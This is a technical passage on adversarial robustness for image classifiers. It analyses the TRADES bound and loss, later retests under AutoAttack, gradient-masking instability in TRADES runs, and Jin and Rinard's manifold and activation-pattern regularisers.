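The result depends on the intervals being as narrow as the perturbation limit. If the intervals stay at 0.1 and the limit falls to 0.01, only inputs within 0.01 of one of the nine internal borders are vulnerable. The best ordinary classifier then has a robust error of 18%, compared with 50% for the constant classifier.

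Another objection is that the example counts a correct answer as an error. When an attacker moves 0.37 to 0.27, the true label changes too, so "negative" is the right answer for the new input. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) had already argued that such a change shouldn't count as adversarial, and that counting it creates the "illusion" of a trade-off. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions of error, which compare the classifier's answer at $X'$ with its answer at $X$, the true label at $X$, or the true label at $X'$. On the alternating distribution, the best ordinary classifier has an error of 100% under the first two and 0% under the third.

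For image benchmarks the choice should matter little, because the usual limits are meant to be too small to change what an image shows, so the true labels at $X$ and $X'$ are the same. The example breaks this assumption. It proves that natural and robust error can conflict, but whether they do on real images is a separate, disputed question.

### Surrogate losses and calibration

An error count is hard to minimise by gradient descent because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a function $\phi$ of the product $\alpha = f(X)Y$ that falls gradually as the score moves in the right direction. A simple example is the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max\{1-\alpha, 0\}$, which is 0 for a confident right answer ($\alpha \ge 1$), 1 at the decision boundary, and larger for wrong answers.

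Minimising a surrogate is only useful if it also leads to few errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this is so. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind are positive with probability $\eta$. If the network gives them the score $\alpha$, their average loss is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, a score with the wrong sign leaves this average strictly above its minimum.

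With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.7$, the average loss for scores between −1 and 1 is $1 - 0.4\alpha$, which reaches its minimum of 0.6 at $\alpha = 1$. If the score has to be zero or negative, the lowest average loss is 1, at $\alpha = 0$. So the wrong answer adds at least 0.4 to the loss. It also adds 0.4 to the error, because the network is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%.

A convex, decreasing loss isn't necessarily calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ for $\alpha \le 0$ and $e^{-\alpha}$ for $\alpha > 0$, which has a kink at zero. For any $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the average loss is exactly zero, so it doesn't indicate which class is more likely.

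The $\psi$-transform turns this comparison into a rate of exchange between loss and error. For each $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$, which is the extra error from the wrong answer, one computes the smallest extra loss that the wrong answer can have. Then $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds this extra loss. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for every classifier and every distribution

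$$\psi\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le \mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss and a star marks the lowest value that any function can reach. If $\phi$ is calibrated, $\psi$ has an inverse, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into a limit on excess error.

For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.01. Other losses give weaker bounds. With the logistic loss $\log_2(1 + e^{-\alpha})$, the two-class version of cross-entropy, the same excess loss allows an excess error of up to about 0.12.

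### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues combines this result with the split of robust error. It applies to calibrated, non-negative losses with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and holds for every distribution, every score function and every $\lambda > 0$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + S_\lambda(f)$$

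$$\text{where} \quad S_\lambda(f) = \mathbb{E} \max_{X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

The inequality on the left follows quickly. Robust error is natural error plus boundary error, so the left-hand side equals $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$, and Bartlett and colleagues' result bounds the excess natural error.

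The inequality on the right replaces boundary error with something that gradient descent can work on. Zhang and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. They drop the condition that the network classifies $X$ correctly. What remains is the probability that some allowed change flips the answer, which can only be larger.
2. They divide the product $f(X')f(X)$ by $\lambda$, which doesn't change its sign.
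3. They replace the count of flipped answers with $\phi$. For the usual decreasing losses, $\phi$ is at least 1 whenever the scores have opposite signs and never negative otherwise, so its average is at least as large as the count.

In the alternating-intervals example, the choice of $\lambda$ affects which classifier has the lower bound. Suppose both classifiers give only the scores 1 and −1, and $\phi$ is the hinge loss. The best ordinary classifier has no excess loss, but an attacker can always make $f(X')f(X)$ equal to −1, so the bound for this classifier is $1 + 1/\lambda$. The always-positive classifier has an average hinge loss of 1, plus a stability term that is zero for $\lambda \le 1$ and $1 - 1/\lambda$ above that. The bounds are therefore 2 and 1 at $\lambda = 1$, and 1.25 and 1.75 at $\lambda = 4$. The true robust errors are 1 and 0.5 whatever the value of $\lambda$, so minimising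 the bound at $\lambda = 4$ selects the classifier with the larger robust error. A bound above 1 is also uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1.

Another limitation is that the theorem compares robust error with the lowest possible *natural* error. On the alternating intervals, the lowest natural error is 0, but every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.5. A large value of the bound could therefore mean either that the classifier is poor or that no robust classifier exists for the problem.

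### Boundary error and instability

Zhang and colleagues replace boundary error with instability, the share of all inputs where some allowed change alters the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Suppose a quarter of all inputs are unstable and correctly classified, and another quarter are unstable and misclassified. The boundary error is 25% and the instability is 50%. Making the misclassified quarter stable would lower the instability but not the robust error, because those inputs would still be misclassified.

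TRADES pulls the outputs for the clean and altered image together whether or not the network classifies the clean image correctly, which *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes as a problem. On a misclassified image, this can make a wrong answer more stable.

However, the difference between instability and boundary error is the share of inputs that are both wrong and unstable, so it can't exceed the natural error. For Mądry and colleagues' network, the difference is at most 12.70 percentage points, compared with a boundary error of at least 40.26%. Dropping the condition that the answer is right also lets the stability term use unlabelled data, because checking an answer requires a label.

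### What "tight" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. The claim rests on Theorem 3.2, which also requires that $\phi(\alpha)$ goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows, as it does for the hinge and logistic losses. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and any $\xi > 0$ however small, there exist a distribution, a function $f$ and a value of $\lambda$ such that $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} = \theta$ and

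$$\psi\big(\theta - S_\lambda(f)\big) \;\le\; \mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi \;\le\; \psi\big(\theta - S_\lambda(f)\big) + \xi$$

The bound is therefore almost exact in at least one case for each $\theta$, but it may still be far too high for a given dataset, network and fixed $\lambda$.

In the proof, Zhang and colleagues construct a case that has little to do with robustness. Their data consist of two points, both at least as likely to be positive as negative, and their classifier always predicts "negative". It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all its excess error comes from misclassification.

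A simple version uses the hinge loss and two points that are each positive with probability 0.7. The always-negative classifier is wrong 70% of the time and the best classifier 30%, so the excess error is 0.4. If the always-negative classifier's score is −0.01 everywhere, its excess hinge loss is 0.404. The product of any two scores is 0.0001, so choosing $\lambda = 0.0001$ makes the stability term zero. The bound is then 0.404 for a true value of 0.4, and scores closer to zero bring the bound closer to 0.4.

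Bartlett and colleagues had used the same two-point construction to show that their bound for ordinary classification was tight. The stability term is at or near zero in Theorem 3.2, so the theorem mostly repeats that result and doesn't show that $S_\lambda$ closely estimates boundary error when boundary error is large.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on real data. They trained a small convolutional network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3 in MNIST, using the hinge loss and a perturbation limit of 0.1. An ordinarily trained network made no errors and had zero loss on the test set, so they took both optimal values to be zero. They estimated the worst-case changes with 20 steps of PGD. Adding their reported gap to the robust error gives the value of the bound:

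| $\lambda$ | Robust error | Bound | Part of the bound from $S_\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57% | 1.24% | 1.17% |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.18% | 1.14% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.31% | 1.27% |
| 5 | 0.66% | 1.25% | 1.21% |

The bound is about twice the robust error in every row. They conclude that it is tight because the gap is less than 0.7 percentage points, but the gap is small mainly because the task is so easy that both numbers are close to zero. The average hinge loss on the labels is under 0.07%, which limits how much the other steps can add, so nearly all of the gap comes from replacing the count of flipped answers with the hinge loss. The same factor of two would make the bound useless for a CIFAR-10 network with a robust error above 50%.

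### From the theorem to a training loss

The theorem suggests minimising the surrogate loss plus the stability term. The loss that Zhang and colleagues use for tasks with many classes differs from the bound in several ways:

- They leave out $\psi^{-1}$ to keep the implementation simple. For the hinge loss this changes nothing, but for the logistic loss $\psi^{-1}$ is steep near zero, so the bound puts more weight on small excess losses than the training loss does.
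- They turn $\lambda$ into a tuning knob. In the theorem it divides the product of scores inside $\phi$, and the bound holds for any positive value. In the multi-class loss it divides the whole stability term, so $1/\lambda$ becomes the trade-off weight, and they choose it by experiment.
- They replace $\phi$ with a multi-class loss, using cross-entropy for the labels and, in practice, the KL divergence to compare the outputs at $X$ and $X'$.
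- They search for the worst $X'$ with PGD, which can miss it, so the computed stability term may be too small.

The TRADES paper describes both the multi-class extension and the approximate search as heuristics, and says that it relies on $\lambda$ to roughly compensate for the missing $\psi^{-1}$.

The switch to KL divergence matters most, because with it the bound no longer holds even for two classes. If a small change to the input moves the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the predicted class changes and $\phi(f(X')f(X)/\lambda)$ would be at least 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. A network can therefore have a tiny stability term while being unstable on every input, as long as its scores stay close to the decision boundary.

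*THAT* (2021), which proposes a rival method, adds that the tightness result is specific to two classes. It contends that on a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet, the many classes with tiny probabilities dominate the KL divergence. This seems plausible for an uncertain network, but the KL divergence multiplies each class's contribution by its probability, so the unlikely classes can dominate only if their probabilities add up to a fair amount or change by very large factors.

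### Later guarantees

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, supplied some of the missing multi-class theory. They proved that for ordinary classification with cross-entropy, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2t}$, where $t$ is the excess loss, provided that the set of available functions is rich enough. For robust classification they analysed a loss with a separate stability term:

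$$\ell(h/\rho, x, y) \; + \; \nu \max_{x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x} \big\| \Delta(x', y) - \Delta(x, y) \big\|_2$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy or a related loss, $h$ gives the scores, $\rho$ and $\nu$ are constants, and $\Delta(x, y)$ lists the gaps between the score of the right class and those of the others. Their bound compares a network's robust error with the best robust error that any network of the same kind can reach, which is a more useful baseline than the best natural error. Their experiments again depart from the theory, setting both constants to 1 although the derivation requires $\nu$ to be at least 3 for ten classes and $\rho = 1$. The method nevertheless beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by at least 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

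Other results concern adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss against the label, $\phi(f(X')Y)$. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is consistent in this setting, meaning that the surrogate loss can approach its minimum while robust error does not. In their counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it is $-1/n$. An attacker can get either answer by moving an input to the centre or away from it, so the robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. Yet as $n$ grows, all the scores approach zero and the worst-case loss approaches its minimum.

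The multi-class form of the TRADES loss also fails on this example. The labels are coin flips, so cross-entropy can't go below $\log 2$. As $n$ grows, cross-entropy approaches $\log 2$ and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the robust error stays at 100%. The objective in Theorem 3.1 doesn't fail in this way. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 1$, its value approaches 2 for these scores, but is only 1 for a constant score of 1.

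Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that such distributions are unusual. Frank proved bounds for adversarial training with two classes that, unlike Theorem 3.1, compare robust error with the lowest achievable robust error. The bounds are simplest when the classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, so that some classifier can have zero robust error. The robust error is then at most the average worst-case loss divided by $\phi(0)$, even for convex losses. The bounds don't cover the two-term loss of TRADES, and it is still unknown whether they are the best possible.

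## The TRADES algorithm and how its results held up

The loss that TRADES minimises in practice is the average over the training images of

$$-\log p_y(x) \; + \; \beta \max_{x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for the image $x$, and $\beta$ is the trade-off weight, $1/\lambda$. The first part is the accuracy term and the second is the stability term. Zhang and colleagues wrote both with the same loss and suggested cross-entropy, but common implementations of the search for $x'$, such as the one in the software library Torchattacks, use the KL divergence. The search comes out the same either way, because $p(x)$ stays fixed while $x'$ moves.

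### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 0.031, which is just under 8/255. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels, and compute the network's output $p(x)$ for each image.
2. Make a copy $x'$ of each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every number in it.
3. Run ten steps of PGD on $x'$ to raise $\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, p(x'))$, moving every number by 0.007 each time.
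4. Compute the accuracy term from $x$ and its label, and the stability term from $x$ and $x'$. Average the total over the batch and move the weights a small distance down its gradient.

The noise in the second step is only about a quarter of one colour level, but the search can't start without it. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD would add nothing to any number and $x'$ would never move. Once the noise is added, the gradient is still tiny, but PGD uses only its sign, so even the first move has the full size of 0.007.

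Ordinary adversarial training doesn't need the offset, because cross-entropy with the label usually has a non-zero gradient at the clean image. This method uses the label both to search for the perturbation and to update the weights, and it never trains the network on the clean image. In TRADES, the label appears only in the accuracy term, which uses the clean image.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave the training images completely random labels. Adversarial training with PGD failed to converge, which they attributed to unstable gradients, but TRADES converged.

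TRADES also differs from virtual adversarial training in how it updates the weights. Miyato and colleagues treat the clean output as a constant, so their penalty can only pull the perturbed output towards it. In TRADES, the gradient passes through both outputs, so training can also reduce the stability term by pulling the clean output towards the perturbed one. This is one way a large $\beta$ can lower clean accuracy.

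### Three inputs and their losses

Suppose there are two classes, the first one is right, and the network gives it a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed copy. The accuracy term is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$, and the stability term is

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

before weighting. With $\beta = 6$ the loss is $0.105 + 6 \times 0.226 = 1.46$. The stability term accounts for 93% of it, even though the perturbation hasn't changed the network's answer. The table compares this input with two others that the network does not get right:

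| Clean output | Perturbed output | Accuracy term | KL divergence | TRADES loss, $\beta = 6$ | Adversarial training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.105 | 0.226 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 2.303 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.511 | 3.76 | 2.30 |

In the second row, the network is confidently wrong and no allowed change to the input alters its output. The stability term is zero for any $\beta$, so only the accuracy term can correct the mistake.

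The third row is the same image after training has half corrected the clean output without affecting the perturbed one. The loss has gone up from 2.30 to 3.76, even though the network is now less wrong. With $\beta = 1$ the loss would have gone down to 1.20, and with a $\beta$ of about 3.2 it would have stayed the same. So at $\beta = 6$ the stability term discourages corrections that don't reach the whole neighbourhood of an image at roughly the same time. In adversarial training, a correction to the clean image alone doesn't change the loss.

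### The original results

Zhang and colleagues first varied $\beta$, using ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and attacking it with 20-step PGD. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the boundary error added (the difference between the two accuracies):

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
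| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

The weight $\beta$ works as intended, but with diminishing returns. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Going from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5, and in the last step in the table, clean accuracy falls three times as much as robust accuracy rises. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, the same range of $\beta$ raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

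The main experiments used WRN-34-10, the same type of wide network as Mądry and colleagues used. With $\beta = 6$, the TRADES network had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only to 56.43%. With $\beta = 1$, it had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% and 47.04%, so TRADES with $\beta = 1$ seemed better on both measures. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the two methods were practically tied, at 96.07% and 96.01% robust accuracy.

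Zhang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks between networks. The TRADES network had 70.14% accuracy on adversarial examples computed on an adversarially trained network. These transferred attacks were weaker than the white-box ones, as expected if the TRADES network's own gradients are informative.

TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The competition used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and attackers could see only the labels each network predicted. The five best attacks from a parallel contest searched for the smallest change to an image that would make each network misclassify it. The average Euclidean length of that change was 11.41% greater for the TRADES entry than for the runner-up. This was a useful test because other people had designed the attacks,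 but the attacks had no access to gradients, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to white-box attacks.

### AutoAttack and the choice of attack loss

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released $\beta = 6$ network, its robust accuracy fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by a similar amount, to 44.04%, so TRADES kept a lead of nine points. This was a good result, because AutoAttack was taking more than 30 points off some other published defences at the time. The TRADES network was 59.43% accurate under the black-box Square Attack, higher than under any of the three white-box attacks, so there was again no sign of gradient masking.

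Most of the drop came from changing the loss that the attack maximises. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 55.28% with cross-entropy and to 53.10% with the ratio loss, almost as low as with all four attacks together.

The KL divergence that TRADES maximises during training makes a much weaker attack than cross-entropy does. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compared PGD attacks with different losses on ResNet-18 and found cross-entropy the strongest. A TRADES network kept 68.87% accuracy when the attack maximised the KL divergence. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, cross-entropy attacks left the same type of network with about 50% accuracy.

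A search that maximises KL divergence from the clean output can choose a harmless change over one that causes an error. Suppose the clean output is (0.6, 0.4) and the first class is right. One allowed change leads to (0.4, 0.6), which is an error, and another leads to (0.9, 0.1), which is a more confident right answer. The KL divergence is 0.08 for the error and 0.31 for the right answer, so the search would choose the second change. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses this by adding cross-entropy with the label to the search, which makes the search depend on labels again.

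### How much of the lead came from the settings

The two networks behind the nine-point lead differ in more than their loss. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while the TRADES code lowers the learning rate at the 75th epoch and stops at the 76th. Stopping early matters because robust accuracy on new images often starts to fall while training continues. Leslie Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that early stopping improves ordinary adversarial training a lot. In Croce and Hein's tests, the network trained by Rice and colleagues reached 53.42%, slightly more than the TRADES network, but it was twice as wide.

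Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, went through the code of more than twenty methods and found that even the basic settings were inconsistent. They looked at two differences between the TRADES code and that of Rice and colleagues in particular:

- Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. TRADES used a strength of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.
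- Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network by their mean and variance. During the search for perturbations, these can come from the current batch ("train mode"), as in Rice and colleagues' code, or from running averages ("eval mode"), as in TRADES.

These settings and how the search starts together changed robust accuracy by about five points, mostly because of weight decay. For adversarial training on WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Switching the batch-normalisation mode changed the AutoAttack result by only 0.26 points, though for TRADES it made a difference of up to about one point.

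Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay. At the original limit of 0.031, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 54.28% over five runs, compared with 53.08% for the released network. A wider version reached 54.39% at a limit of 8/255, which returned TRADES to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods that use no additional data.

Their experiments also allow a fairer comparison of the two losses, with the same network, weight decay (0.0005), batch-normalisation mode (eval) and limit (8/255):

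| Network | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.48% | 48.75% | 81.45% | 49.06% |
| WRN-34-10 | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% |
| WRN-34-20 | 87.62% | 53.14% | 86.43% | 54.39% |

TRADES's lead over adversarial training shrinks from nine points to less than two, and its clean accuracy is between one and two points lower. Better settings therefore improved adversarial training by roughly eight points, far more than changing the loss did. On ResNet-18, the gain of 0.31 points may be partly noise, since repeated TRADES runs on the wide network varied by about 0.1.

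The claim that TRADES with $\beta = 1$ does better on both measures doesn't hold up well either. Even with the lower weight decay, Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained WRN-34-10 kept 52.08% accuracy under ten-step PGD with five restarts, more than the 49.14% that TRADES kept under 20-step PGD. TRADES still had the higher clean accuracy, 88.64% against 86.14%. Its clearest remaining advantage is that one can set $\beta$ to choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy, whereas ordinary adversarial training has no such weight.

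### Runs that only look robust

The TRADES stability term resembles adversarial logit pairing, whose apparent robustness often came from gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES can produce masking too, but only in some runs. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, with $\beta = 3$. These two runs differ only in their random seed:

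| | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run scores higher on clean accuracy and under PGD, the two measures people usually watch during training, but its robust accuracy is half that of the regular run. Someone who chose between the two networks by PGD score would therefore keep the less robust one.

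Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack by at least eight points. They then counted unstable runs under different conditions, with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Data and batch size | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CIFAR-100, 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
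| CIFAR-100, 256 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, 512 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 256 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Small values of $\beta$, small batches, many classes and high learning rates all make masking more likely. With batches of 128 and $\beta = 3$, every run was unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, and no run was unstable at 0.01. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual, but lowering it during training didn't solve the problem at $\beta = 1$. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

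This matters little for the main CIFAR-10 result, which used $\beta = 6$ and held up under Square Attack. Zhang and colleagues tested the lower values of $\beta$ only with PGD, so those results are less certain. The risk is greater on datasets with many classes, particularly if someone lowers $\beta$ to improve clean accuracy and checks robustness only with PGD.

Li and colleagues explain this as the network overfitting to the search used in training. The computed stability term can shrink because the network becomes stable, or because its loss surface becomes so rugged that ten steps of PGD no longer find the harmful perturbations. Several observations fit the second possibility. In some epochs of an unstable run, training accuracy was higher on perturbed images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the perturbations are harmful. When the instability began, the gradient of the stability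 term spiked in the same batches as the gradient of the whole loss, while the gradient of the accuracy term stayed fairly steady. These are correlations within individual runs, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

To detect the problem during training, they used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If an attack started at $x$ and ended at $x^k$, and $g$ is the gradient of the attack's loss at $x^k$, then

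$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x, \, g \rangle$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g$, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the limit if the surface continued in a straight line from $x^k$. Take an image with a single number, a limit of 0.03 and a gradient of 2. If the attack has moved the number up by 0.03, FOSC is $0.06 - 0.06 = 0$, and the attack has done all it can. If it has ended up 0.03 below the start, FOSC is $0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12$, and the attack has stopped in the wrong place. A high average means that PGD is failing to converge, which is typical of a rugged surface.

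Some unstable runs recovered on their own. At epoch 142 of one run, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and FOSC fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues think that a difficult batch caused an unusually large update, which moved the weights out of the rugged region. To imitate this, they compute FOSC on validation images after each epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never save a network whose FOSC is too high.

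On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. It therefore repairs failed runs but does not make TRADES more robust than usual. Using $\beta = 6$ is simpler and avoids nearly all of the failures in the table, but it may reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, treats masking in TRADES as an open problem and describes the wider question of gradient masking as "still evolving". In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure in adversarial training with one-step attacks. There too, accuracy under the training attack can rise above clean accuracy while accuracy under multi-step PGD falls to almost zero. One such network, trained with a limit of 8/255, withstood one-step changes of 6/255 but did much worse against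 changes of 2/255, so it had adapted to particular step sizes.

Their warning measure is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes both gradients, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. The KL divergence between clean and attacked outputs, the quantity in the TRADES stability term, changed later than the similarity did.

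## March 2020: a manifold regulariser that seemed robust and was not

In March 2020, Jin and Rinard posted the first version of their paper on manifold regularisation. It reported higher robust accuracy than TRADES, using a training method that never searched for a harmful perturbation. The method tested their hypothesis that training for accuracy and stability separately produces robustness as a by-product. TRADES also separates the two, but it runs PGD at every training step to compute its stability term. Jin and Rinard instead used two penalties that need only the training images and random perturbations of them.

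### Differences between images in a batch

One penalty is a variant of the manifold regulariser of Belkin and colleagues. For every pair of different images in a training batch, it divides the squared difference between the network's outputs by the squared distance between the images. Apart from a constant factor, it is

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|^2}{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}$$

Each ratio is the square of the average slope of $f$ between the two images. Belkin and colleagues' Gaussian weights fall so fast with distance that CIFAR-10 images barely affect each other. Here, doubling the distance between two images divides their weight by four, so every pair contributes something.

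The distances between images are still much too large for the purpose. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two random images are roughly 20 apart in Euclidean distance, while changing every value by 8/255 moves an image only 1.74. If a score falls by 1 between two images, the penalty is the same whether the score falls steadily over the whole distance or drops all at once just beside one of the images, where an attacker could exploit the drop.

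With this penalty alone, Jin and Rinard reported 22% robust accuracy, compared with about 0% for an ordinary network. There was already reason for caution. Clean logit pairing also pulls together the outputs for different images, and in Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the little robustness it seemed to give disappeared under a stronger attack. The later retests of Jin and Rinard's work used a network trained with both penalties, so they don't show how much of the 22% was real.

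### Counting the units that switch

The other penalty uses the activity of units inside the network. Most units in a modern image classifier are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\max(0, z)$. A unit is active if $z$ is positive. An image's activation pattern records which units are active for that image, and the Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units that differ.

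As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of its input, so if no unit switches anywhere within the perturbation limit, the network is exactly linear there. Jin and Rinard wanted the network to give roughly the same output around an image and to compute it in roughly the same way.

A linear function can still be steep, so keeping the activation pattern fixed doesn't guarantee a stable answer. It does make the gradient at the image valid for the whole neighbourhood. This should make attacks easier, because a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign would then raise any score difference as far as the limit allows. By contrast, k-Winners-Take-All is a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so small changes to the image change the pattern abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% by averaging over 20,000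 small perturbations to estimate a smoother gradient. Jin and Rinard's penalty would have prevented this kind of gradient masking if it had worked as intended.

To compute the penalty, they take a random corner of the box of allowed images, by moving each of the 3,072 numbers either up or down by the full limit $\epsilon$. They then take the opposite corner, where every move has the reverse sign:

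$$x^+ = x + \rho, \qquad x^- = x - \rho, \qquad \rho \in \{-\epsilon, +\epsilon\}^{3072}$$

The penalty compares the activation patterns at $x^+$ and $x^-$.

### Replacing the count with a smooth function

Gradient descent can't minimise the Hamming distance directly, for the same reason it can't minimise an error count. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't switch any unit, so the gradient is zero.

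Jin and Rinard's substitute, for a unit whose weighted sum is $z^+$ at one corner and $z^-$ at the other, is

$$H_\alpha = \big| \tanh(\alpha z^+) - \tanh(\alpha z^-) \big|$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and does most of its rising near zero. As $\alpha$ grows it approaches a step, and $H_\alpha$ approaches 2 for a unit that switches and 0 for one that doesn't, which is twice the Hamming count. They set $\alpha = 8$. These examples show the effect:

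| $z^+$ and $z^-$ | Does the unit switch? | Hamming count | $H_\alpha$ with $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | yes | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 and −0.05 | yes | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | no | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.0007 |

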